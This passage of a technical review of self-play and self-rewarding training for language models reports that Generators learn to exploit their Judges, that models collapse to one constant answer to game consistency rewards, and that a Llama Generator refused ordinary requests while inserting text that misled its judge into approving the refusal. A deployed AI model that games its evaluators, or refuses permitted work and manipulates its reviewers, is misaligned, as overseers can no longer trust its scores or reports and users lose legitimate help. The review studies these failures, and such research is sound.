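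A KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a small difference in reward can overwhelm a weak penalty, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a similar result for whole strategies. CORY may well preserve variety, but testing this would require sampling many continuations of the same opening and comparing them.

### Two adapters that draft and challenge

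Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, has the two models compete. Both are LoRA adapters on one frozen base model, so the second adds about 2% to memory use instead of doubling it. The main experiment uses Qwen3-0.6B on difficult mathematics problems with known answers. At each training step, one adapter is the drafter and the other is the challenger:

1. The drafter writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The challenger reads a summary of each solution, with the final answer removed, and writes one solution in response to each.
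3. GRPO updates the drafter, which earns its reward for correct answers in the right format.
4. GRPO updates the challenger, which earns the same kind of reward plus a bonus for being right when the draft was wrong.
5. The adapters swap roles for the next step.

After training, the two adapters are still used together. One writes a draft, and the other reads a summary of it and gives the final answer. Beliaev rotates the roles during training because an adapter with a fixed role would practise only one task, either solving from scratch or solving after seeing a rival adapter's work. Prompt bias is not the reason to rotate here, since each adapter could keep its training role when the two are used together.

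Beliaev presents Agon as a way to grade reasoning, which an answer key can't do. In this account, a solution loses if the rival exploits a flaw in it. But the drafter's reward depends only on its own answer and format, so it loses nothing when the challenger finds its mistake, and only the challenger is competing. This may also be why competition helped in Agon but hurt in CORY, since a drafter in Agon gains nothing by misleading its partner.

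### The reward for each outcome

Let c(a) be 1 if the draft is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c(b) be the same for the challenger's answer. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the challenger earns

2c(b) + c(b)(1 − c(a))

Beliaev also trained with a cooperative reward, 2c(b), which ignores whether the draft was right. A third version adds the margin between the two, c(b) − c(a), to the cooperative reward. The three compare as follows:

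| Draft | Challenger | Cooperative | With margin | Agon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The challenger can't change the draft, so it can affect its reward only by getting its own answer right. Under Agon's reward, a right answer is worth 3 points more than a wrong one after a wrong draft and 2 points more after a right draft, so the challenger has more to gain where its rival failed. Under the other two rewards, the gain is the same whether the draft is right or wrong, at 3 points with the margin and 2 with the cooperative reward. The margin still looks the most competitive of the three, because the challenger loses a point for failing where the draft succeeded.

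The same argument in terms of gradients starts from the basic rule of this kind of training, which moves the model by reward × ∇ln p(b), averaged over the answers b that it might give. The margin's subtracted term contributes

−c(a) × Σ p(b) ∇ln p(b) = −c(a) × ∇Σ p(b) = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 however the model changes. This leaves 3c(b) of the margin reward, and GRPO removes the factor of 3 when it divides by the standard deviation.

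GRPO's normalisation makes this result approximate, but it still holds well in, for example, a group that contains each of the four outcomes once. With the margin, the advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is 1.90 after either kind of draft. With Agon's reward, it is 2.31 after a wrong draft and 1.54 after a right one.

Agon's bonus works only if the drafts in a group differ. If all eight drafts are wrong, every right answer earns 3 points, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus. Beliaev tested a version in which a single hidden draft set the bonus for the whole group. It scored 32%, about the same as ordinary GRPO at 30%, as expected if the bonus cancels out.

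The bonus might also help without any competition, simply by weighting examples by difficulty, since it gives more weight to correct answers that the challenger reached from an unhelpful starting point. Beliaev acknowledges this possibility and notes that the experiments can't distinguish it from competitive pressure.

### What rotation added

Beliaev trained on 3,000 problems and tested on another 300. All the trained models in this table started from Qwen3-0.6B:

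| Method | Passes per problem at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1 | 23% |
| GRPO | 1 | 30% |
| Untrained model, with two samples revised after reading each other | 2 | 34% |
| GRPO, revising its own first answer | 2 | 35% |
| Cooperative reward | 2 | 46% |
| With margin | 2 | 49% |
| Agon, fixed roles | 2 | 52% |
| Agon, rotating roles | 2 | 61% |

In the headline comparison, Agon scored 61% and GRPO scored 30%, but Agon makes two passes over each problem. With two passes, GRPO reached 35%, which narrows the gap to 26 points. The comparison between fixed and rotating roles needs no such adjustment because both runs used two passes.

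Rotation added 9 points, which is somewhat surprising because each rotating adapter spent only half its training time in each role and so had less practice at the job it did in the test. Solving from scratch and solving with a draft in view apparently have enough in common that practice at one helps with the other. Rotation might help less in *Stronger-MAS*, where the planner and tool user did different jobs and could not replace each other.

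Some of the gain may come from better drafts. Working alone, a drafter from the rotating pair scored 46%, compared with 30% for GRPO, although it had trained on only about a quarter as many solutions written from scratch. Beliaev suspects that checking and reworking a rival's solutions also made it better at solving problems alone, but did not run a control to test this. A fixed drafter never gets this practice. If it scored close to 30% working alone, weaker drafts would explain much of the difference between the fixed and rotating pairs, but Beliaev does not report its score.

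Agon's advantage over GRPO shrank as the Qwen3 models grew, from 31 points at 0.6B to 24 at 1.7B and 12 at 4B, where Agon scored 71% and GRPO 59%. The advantage was 20 points on Qwen3.5-2B and 15 on a Gemma 4 model. On programming problems with the 1.7B model, GRPO solved 24%, the cooperative version 29% and Agon 34%. These runs all compare a two-pass system with a one-pass baseline. Beliaev tested fixed roles only on the smallest model and only in mathematics, so it is unknown whether the benefit of rotation also shrinks as models grow.

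### How firm the nine points are

The 9-point gap between the fixed and rotating pairs is 27 of the 300 test problems. If the pairs were equally good, chance variation on the test would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time, treating the two scores as independent. This is reasonable evidence of a difference between these trained pairs, but weaker evidence of a difference between the methods, because Beliaev trained every model once and two runs of the same reinforcement learning method can differ by several points. The published confidence intervals, such as 55.2% to 66.6% for Agon, do not include variation between runs.

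The way Beliaev chose the final score also slightly favours rotation. Either adapter can draft while the other answers, and Beliaev tried both orders on the test problems and reported the better score. With rotating roles, the two orders should be about equally good, and taking the higher of two noisy scores can add as much as 1.6 points on average. The gain is smaller with fixed roles because only one order matches the training.

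The size of the other effects is another reason for caution. Replacing the cooperative reward with Agon's raised accuracy by 15 points, a large gain for a modest change. The new reward only raises the value of a right answer after a wrong draft from 2 to 3, and the difference cancels out in any group where the drafts were all right or all wrong. The gain may be real, but repeated runs would show whether it is typical. Replication by another group would be especially valuable because Beliaev is an independent researcher and the paper's only author.

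Beliaev also attributes part of Agon's success to having two models with different blind spots, but did not measure how different the models became. Both began as the same base model, with a little random noise in one adapter. As a control, a single adapter trained to improve its own drafts reached 32% accuracy, compared with 46% for the cooperative pair. The control also had fewer trainable parameters and a different prompt, so the comparison can't show that the partner's different errors caused the gap.

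A better-matched control is needed to separate the effect of swapping roles from the effect of practicing both. One such control would be a single adapter, trained without a partner but with Agon's reward and prompts, that writes drafts and challenges them itself. If it also reached about 61%, the result would be due to learning both roles rather than to swapping them.

### Swapping the generator and the judge

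Neither method rotated the scorer. Both used an answer key for mathematics, while CORY scored film reviews with a sentiment classifier and Agon scored programs by running tests. If the classifier overrates strings of praise, it does so whichever model is the pioneer. These experiments therefore can't show whether rotation stops a Generator from exploiting a Judge, or whether regular judging helps a model keep its ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

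No published experiment appears to isolate a swap between Generator and Judge. Several come near it but vary something else:

- Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel*, had three models that handle both images and text answer the same questions and grade all the answers. Their average score on 15 benchmarks rose from about 48% to 57% in three rounds. Every model held both roles all the time, so there was no swap to test.
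- *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) compares a separately trained Generator and critic with one model that switches between the roles by prompt. The single model's answers improved less. Its final critiques were also right less often than its first impressions, at 62.9% and 66.0%. This is evidence about shared weights.
- *JudgeRLVR* (2026) trains one model to judge first and to generate afterwards, with a comparison run that mixes the two kinds of training before the generating stage. It tests the order of the roles within a single model.
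- *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a "generator and verifier swap", but this exchanges trained models for untrained ones after training is over. The system fixed 31.9% of software issues with neither role trained, 36.5% with a trained verifier, 38.5% with a trained generator and 43.0% with both.

In *Co-RL* (2026), models supply one another's training labels, but all of them do the same job.

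*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to two models that swap roles. It trains four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with its own weights. For every problem, one copy writes a solution, one criticises it, and one reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3. The system picks a copy at random for each step, so all four switch between writing and judging. Training uses no answer key. The solver's reward is (score − 1)/2 and the critic's is 1 minus that, so the critic gains by finding real faults. The scorer gets no reward for any readable score and loses a point for an unreadable one.

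On seven benchmarks, the trained models working alone improved by an average of 1.5 points, while models trained with a self-rewarding loop did not improve. The gain was 9.8 points when the trained models worked together in AutoGen, a framework for conversations between models, but they still scored lower on every benchmark than a single untrained model working alone.

Xue and colleagues cite average rewards that stay near 0.5 as a sign of stable training. But the solver's and critic's rewards for each solution always add up to 1, so their average would be 0.5 even if the scores were completely arbitrary.

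There was no run with fixed roles, so it is unclear how much rotation contributed to the gains. Rotation alone was not enough to keep the Judge reliable. In one variant with two models, Xue and colleagues removed the scorer. The critics' verdicts then determined the solver's reward, and critics were rewarded for agreeing with one another. The models soon approved every solution, since this increased their reward in both roles, and the reward climbed towards its maximum. In another variant, they removed the critic, and the models judged more and more strictly, so the reward fell. Both variants ended up less accurate than the untrained model, even though the models were still swapping roles at random.

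## When the generator learns to convince the judge

When a Judge's scores rise during training, the answers may have improved, or the Generator may have found errors the Judge misses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* distinguishes the two by checking a self-rewarding loop's answers to school mathematics problems against a hidden answer key.

### The hidden answer key

The main experiment trains Qwen3-4B on GSM8K for two rounds. In each round, the model writes four answers to each of 128 problems, each with a final number and a short trace of its working. It then scores the answers' correctness from 0 to 1 and accepts those that score 0.5 or more. DPO then trains the model on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem.

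The audit uses 1,319 separate test problems. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the Judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge–truth gap, the first share minus the second, reached 0.74. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy still showed no clear change.

The wrong answers that the Judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so length bias doesn't explain this result. The later answers were neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

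A control run tested whether DPO itself caused the inflated acceptance. It used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers for matching the key. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge–truth gap changed by less than 0.01. When the Judge's verdicts were the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points in the same comparison and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from training on the verdicts.

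The generator doesn't always learn to convince the judge. In five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both Generator and Judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

### Where the gap comes from

Two error rates and the Generator's accuracy determine the gap. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the Judge accepts (the true-positive rate) and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). Then

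acceptance = a × t + (1 − a) × f

gap = acceptance − a = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651, which gives

acceptance = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

gap = 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507

The first figure matches the measured 72%. The second shows that about two thirds of the final gap existed before any self-play, because the untrained Judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers. Self-play added the remaining 0.23 by raising f to about 0.9.

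Since neither f nor t can exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* calls this a falsifiable bound, but it would hold for any Judge, simply because acceptance can't go above 100%. (The paper puts the accuracy from before training into the formula, so a large enough fall in accuracy could break that version.) How close the gap comes to the ceiling is more informative:

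| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The headline result comes from an artificial setting in which the Generator had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning turned off. This kept its accuracy low on problems that the same model mostly solves when it can reason. With reasoning allowed, the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13.

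The Judge was still unreliable in the third row, where it accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the Generator gave few wrong answers. The same weakness matters more on tasks that the Generator often fails even with reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, solved about 30% of recent programming problems, and its gap was 0.275 before any training.

Even without training, selection can widen the gap between the share of programs the Judge accepts and the share that pass the tests. When the Judge picked among 16 attempts at each programming problem, it accepted about 88% of the programs it picked, but only 29% passed, barely more than the 27% for a single attempt. The gap had grown to 59 percentage points.

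### Other judges accept the same errors

A model might learn errors that fool only itself. To check, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* had other models grade the Qwen3-4B answers from before and after self-play. These are the results for the run with the smallest effect:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Correct answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
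| Qwen3-4B (itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after self-play, although only the first was used in training. The panel in the last row, which accepts an answer only if all three families do, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The figure averaged 65% over the three runs.

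The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 24% of the time before training and 47% afterwards (the product of their individual rates). The actual figures were 44% and 55%. Much of the panel's weakness therefore predates self-play, and training then made the individual judges worse.

A made-up example shows why judges fail together. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers, so three independent judges would all accept 12.5%. But they all respond to the same thing, and the real figure is

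0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

If the Generator learns to make every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts 72.9% of them. The paper proves that majority voting has the same problem, and so does any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. The proof assumes that the judges respond only to plausibility, so it doesn't cover a judge that gets its information another way, such as by running a program.

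Training the Generator against the panel raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Panels have this weakness even when nobody trains against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With n judges and an average correlation r between their errors, the number of independent votes that they are worth is

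n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

Panels can still be useful because it may not be clear in advance which judge is best. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, also found only about 2.6 effective votes, but its panel beat every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a model family already on the panel.

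### Do judges simply favor their own work?

The Qwen Judge was grading its own answers, so one possible explanation is self-preference bias, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 preferred their own news summaries to those written by other models and by people. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own summaries, the models favored those summaries more strongly, and the researchers suspected that recognition caused the preference.

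But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a math problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

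Even that figure may have little to do with who wrote the answer, because a model that got a question wrong is likely to misjudge anyone's answer to it. To correct for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often chose the other model's answer too. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the correction.

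Current models still seem somewhat biased toward their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias was about as large without a rubric. Physicians have not finished checking the answers, so a model that disagreed with the other judges may sometimes have been right.

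Familiar writing may matter more than knowing who the author is. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the authors' names, the bias shrank slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had picked each set. But they gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

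Precise criteria and greater capability don't remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were still over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. Using a committee of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of about equal quality and found that more capable models were often no less biased. Having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

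Self-preference can't be the main cause of the inflation in the Qwen experiment, because the Generator's training pairs contained only its own answers, so any bonus from self-preference would apply to right and wrong answers alike. Gemma also accepted slightly more of the final wrong answers than Qwen did, although it hadn't written any of them. The more serious problem is that different models accept the same mistakes. Using a judge from another family still helps somewhat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking by another family often helps more than self-checking.

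### Making the judge answer first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tried telling the Judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure. On 128 of the test problems, the Judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers that the Generator wrote after self-play.

A stricter procedure worked far better. The Judge still sees the candidate answer throughout, but it must write down its own answer before comparing the two, and the candidate passes only if they match. False positives fell to 1.2%, or about one accepted wrong answer instead of 64. The Judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8B as the Judge, the false-positive rate was 3.5%.

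If the Judge answers independently, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it couldn't see the candidate, so the limit is 7%. The Judge that was only told to solve the problem had a false-positive rate ten times that limit. Either the candidate influenced its solution, which the paper calls anchoring, or it never properly solved the problem.

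The Judge can also work without seeing the candidate. On the full test set, this blind version accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after self-play. When used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The Generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the new reward prevented the inflation without making the model better at mathematics.

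Some of the improvement may come from having room to reason rather than from answering first. The ordinary Judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation. The blind solver in the Gemma runs had 2,048 tokens and could reason. In the main experiment, the Judge that answered first got 97% of problems right, while the same model got about 30% right with its reasoning suppressed, so the Judge evidently had room to work the problems out.

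The programming test is fairer in this respect because both versions of the Judge had room for long reasoning, but the improvement was smaller. When Qwen3-8B picked among 16 programs, answering first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. When Qwen3-1.7B picked, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637 because most of its own solutions were wrong.

The method therefore needs a Judge that can already solve the task, and the Judge's own answer then in effect serves as the answer key. Like a self-consistency reward, which favors answers that agree with the model's other answers, this offers no protection against a mistake the model makes every time.

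### When no single answer is right

Unlike a sum, which has one correct answer, a condolence letter can be written well in many ways. If the Judge wrote its own letter first and rewarded resemblance to it, the Generator would learn to imitate that letter, which leads directly to mode collapse. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* suggests that the Judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work.

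Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran an experiment close to the rubric version. They treated the verdicts of the large model gpt-oss-120b as the truth, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, and then trained Generators against those judges. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, every Generator eventually exploited them. Most ended with nearly perfect scores from the small judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

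The researchers then gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request. gpt-oss-120b had written each rubric from the request and general grading rules, before any answer existed. The trained judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement, but the Generators still exploited the judge.

Having judges reason before scoring did not solve the problem, even though the Generators' scores from gpt-oss-120b now rose as well. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B Generator and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

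Persuasive wording cannot make a wrong answer match an answer key, but it can fool a stronger model used in place of the key, which is a serious problem for auditing open-ended training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) audits its runs by tracking the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this gap would have been reassuringly small, and people found the trick only by reading the outputs.

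Rubrics also have faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger models were harder to exploit as judges applying medical and scientific rubrics, but even with these judges, answers became more complete while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. A rubric that mostly checks whether certain points are present rewards the Generator for adding material and may not penalize false additions.

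*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the evidence can't settle. In one example, an answer that confidently gave a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one. Locking this rubric in advance would not have helped, because the rubric itself was wrong.

Committing first is more promising for the parts of an open-ended task that have definite answers, like the dates and names that the Judge in *SCOPE* checks. The Judge would still have to read the writing to assess its quality.

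## Rewards when there is no answer key

A Judge that has to answer first can check only the problems it can solve. For other problems, researchers have tried to build rewards from models' answers and judgments, without an answer key or human data. The simplest of these rewards counts how many answers agree.

### Agreement as a reward

If a model attempts a mathematics problem many times, its most common answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this majority answer in place of an answer key. For each problem the model writes n solutions, and the reward for a solution y is

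r(y) = 1 if answer(y) is the most common of the n answers, and 0 otherwise

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 solutions per problem, and tested it on three sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on. With two of their three training sets, its best accuracy was about double its accuracy before training and matched that of a model trained with the answer key. With the third training set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with the answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with the answer key, and then fell.

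Majority voting can help even on hard problems because a wrong label still produces many correct rewards. Suppose eight attempts give one wrong answer twice, the correct answer once and five other wrong answers once each. The majority answer is wrong, but only three of the eight rewards are wrong, because the other five solutions correctly get 0. This protection disappears as the model becomes more consistent. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, all eight rewards are wrong.

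When accuracy fell on DAPO, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy earns the maximum reward under the formula, because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Every attempt gave the same answer and so earned the full reward. When all the rewards are equal, only the KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the model back towards its old behavior.

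### The role of initial confidence

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO to compare majority voting with four rewards for confidence, which are computed from the probabilities the model gives its own tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five rewards, but the failures looked different across rewards.

One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 50-token answer 0.005, so the model learned to be brief. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty across all the tokens. Repeating a predictable phrase lowers that average, so the model learned to pad its answers with repetition. Performance declined only gradually with majority voting and with a reward for making each next-token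 prediction as far from uniform as possible. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting, and majority voting with the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Their theory explains the early rise. Under a KL penalty of weight β, each exact update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β at 1, three updates raise an answer's probability from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result. As in Fu and colleagues' theory of self-rewarding, this happens whether or not the answer is correct, so training helps only if the model's most common answers are already mostly right.

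He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using one of the confidence rewards. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether it was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In another test, training on a problem where the reward mostly favored wrong solutions still led the model to solve two other problems without training on them. But these were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the first test, so the model was probably already close to solving them.

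The theory doesn't explain the worst collapses because it assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. If that were true, accuracy would settle at that of the original majority vote, which is usually an improvement. But a model that answers 0 to everything has abandoned its original majority answers. This can happen because the same weights answer every problem, so training on one changes the answers to others. Shafayat et al. suspect that the number of problems matters for this reason. When they trained on just the 30 problems of one competition, the model settled on an answer to each and stopped changing. With thousands of new problems, it kept getting rewards for consistency and eventually gave the same answer to all of them. He et al. also found small datasets safer, even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

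The remedies that Shafayat and colleagues tried fit this account:

- They computed the majority answers once, with the starting model, and never updated them. Training became much more stable and accuracy was about as good. These fixed labels act as a frozen Judge, and here a Judge that kept changing added little except instability.
- They trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. The model then improved for three passes through the data and did about as well as with the answer key on the full set. They could pick out the easy problems by how often the model agreed with itself, a filter that some systems also apply to problems they write themselves.
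- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a labeled 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems. This requires an outside signal, though a small one.

CoVerRL instead has the model check its majority answers, to escape what Pan and colleagues call the "consensus trap". None of these remedies changes the basic limitation, which the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes as the lack of any independent guarantee that the consensus is correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) says it is still unclear how to tell in advance whether a given model and dataset will work.

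### Scoring answers by the comparisons they win

Two good stories never match word for word, so majority voting can't reward them. In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B compares its own answers instead. For each prompt, the model writes four answers, then acts as Judge and compares every pair four times, twice in each order, giving 24 verdicts. An answer's reward is the share of the 24 verdicts it wins. This is a version of the Copeland method, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their results in one-to-one contests.

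In this made-up example, each row shows how often an answer beat each of the others:

| | Beat A | Beat B | Beat C | Beat D | Wins | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 0.375 | +1.34 |
| Answer B | 0 | – | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.292 | +0.45 |
| Answer C | 0 | 1 | – | 4 | 5 | 0.208 | −0.45 |
| Answer D | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 3 | 0.125 | −1.34 |

The verdicts contain a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats D, and D usually beats A, but counting wins still produces a ranking.

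The same ranking provides the Judge's reward. A verdict earns 1 if it favors the answer with the higher reward, −1 if it favors the one with the lower reward, and 0 if the two rewards are equal. In the example, 20 verdicts earn 1, while the three that favor D over A and the one that favors C over B earn −1. GRPO then trains the model on the answers and the verdicts together, without a KL penalty.

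This is a self-consistency reward for verdicts, and it has the same weakness as majority voting. The Judge preferred D to A three times out of four, perhaps because D was right about something that A got wrong, and training will teach it to stop. A Judge that consistently preferred the most flattering answer would get the maximum reward. The scoring does guard against two biases, position and length. The order of the answers is reversed half the time, so a Judge that always picked the first one would give every answer the same number of wins, and its verdicts would all earn 0. To control length, a win counts only if the two answers differ in length by less than 20%, and it counts slightly more if the winner is the shorter one. As a side effect, an answer much longer or shorter than the other three can't win and gets the lowest possible reward, however good it is.

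Ou and colleagues compared SERL with other ways of training Qwen3-8B on its own judgments. These are the AlpacaEval 2.0 results:

| | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.37% | 55.07% |
| Self-rewarding | 51.29% | 53.69% |
| Meta-rewarding | 54.73% | 55.93% |
| DPO with new self-judged pairs throughout training | 54.07% | 59.74% |
| SERL | 59.90% | 69.88% |
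| SERL without the Judge's reward | 54.50% | 65.47% |
| SERL without the Generator's reward | 51.47% | 54.95% |

SERL's answers were slightly shorter than the original model's, so length doesn't explain the gain. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, SERL also beat the original model 62.8% of the time at summarizing news and 61.5% at writing stories. It performed about as well as Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. The comparison with self-rewarding and meta-rewarding is not quite even, because Ou and colleagues left out the human-derived grading examples that both methods normally start from, so that no method had outside help. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the self-rewarding loop worked poorly without those examples.

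Rewarding the Judge added 5.4 points to the length-controlled win rate, which is better evidence for training the Judge than *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provided. Training only the Judge did not improve the answers, but in CoVerRL, practice at judging seemed to improve them directly.

All the tests used models as evaluators. Ou and colleagues repeated some comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and got similar results, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same developer and probably share many errors. SERL's gains also came within 48 training steps, while majority voting on DAPO appeared to work for several hundred. Tests like these would also miss mode collapse. Ou and colleagues do raise this concern about a rival method that rewards the probability of the whole answer, arguing that concentrating on likely answers conflicts with varied and creative writing.

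### Models that reward one another

With majority voting, a model's most common answer becomes its training label, so a confidently wrong model trains on its own wrong answers. In *Co-RL*, each model gets its labels from a different model. Two models with separate weights each attempt the same problem 12 times, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the other model's majority answer. Neither model sees the other's work. With three models, each labels the next in a ring.

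The theory behind this treats every problem as having one right answer and one wrong one. A model trained on its own majority vote ends up always right if it starts above 50% and always wrong if it starts below. With two models, each one moves towards whatever the other's majority says. If model A starts at 90% and model B at 20%, A's labels pull B up while B's labels pull A down. B passes 50% first, and from then on both improve. The outcome depends on whether the two starting probabilities add up to more than 1:

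| Model A starts at | Model B starts at | Trained separately | Trained on each other's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 70% | 20% | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |
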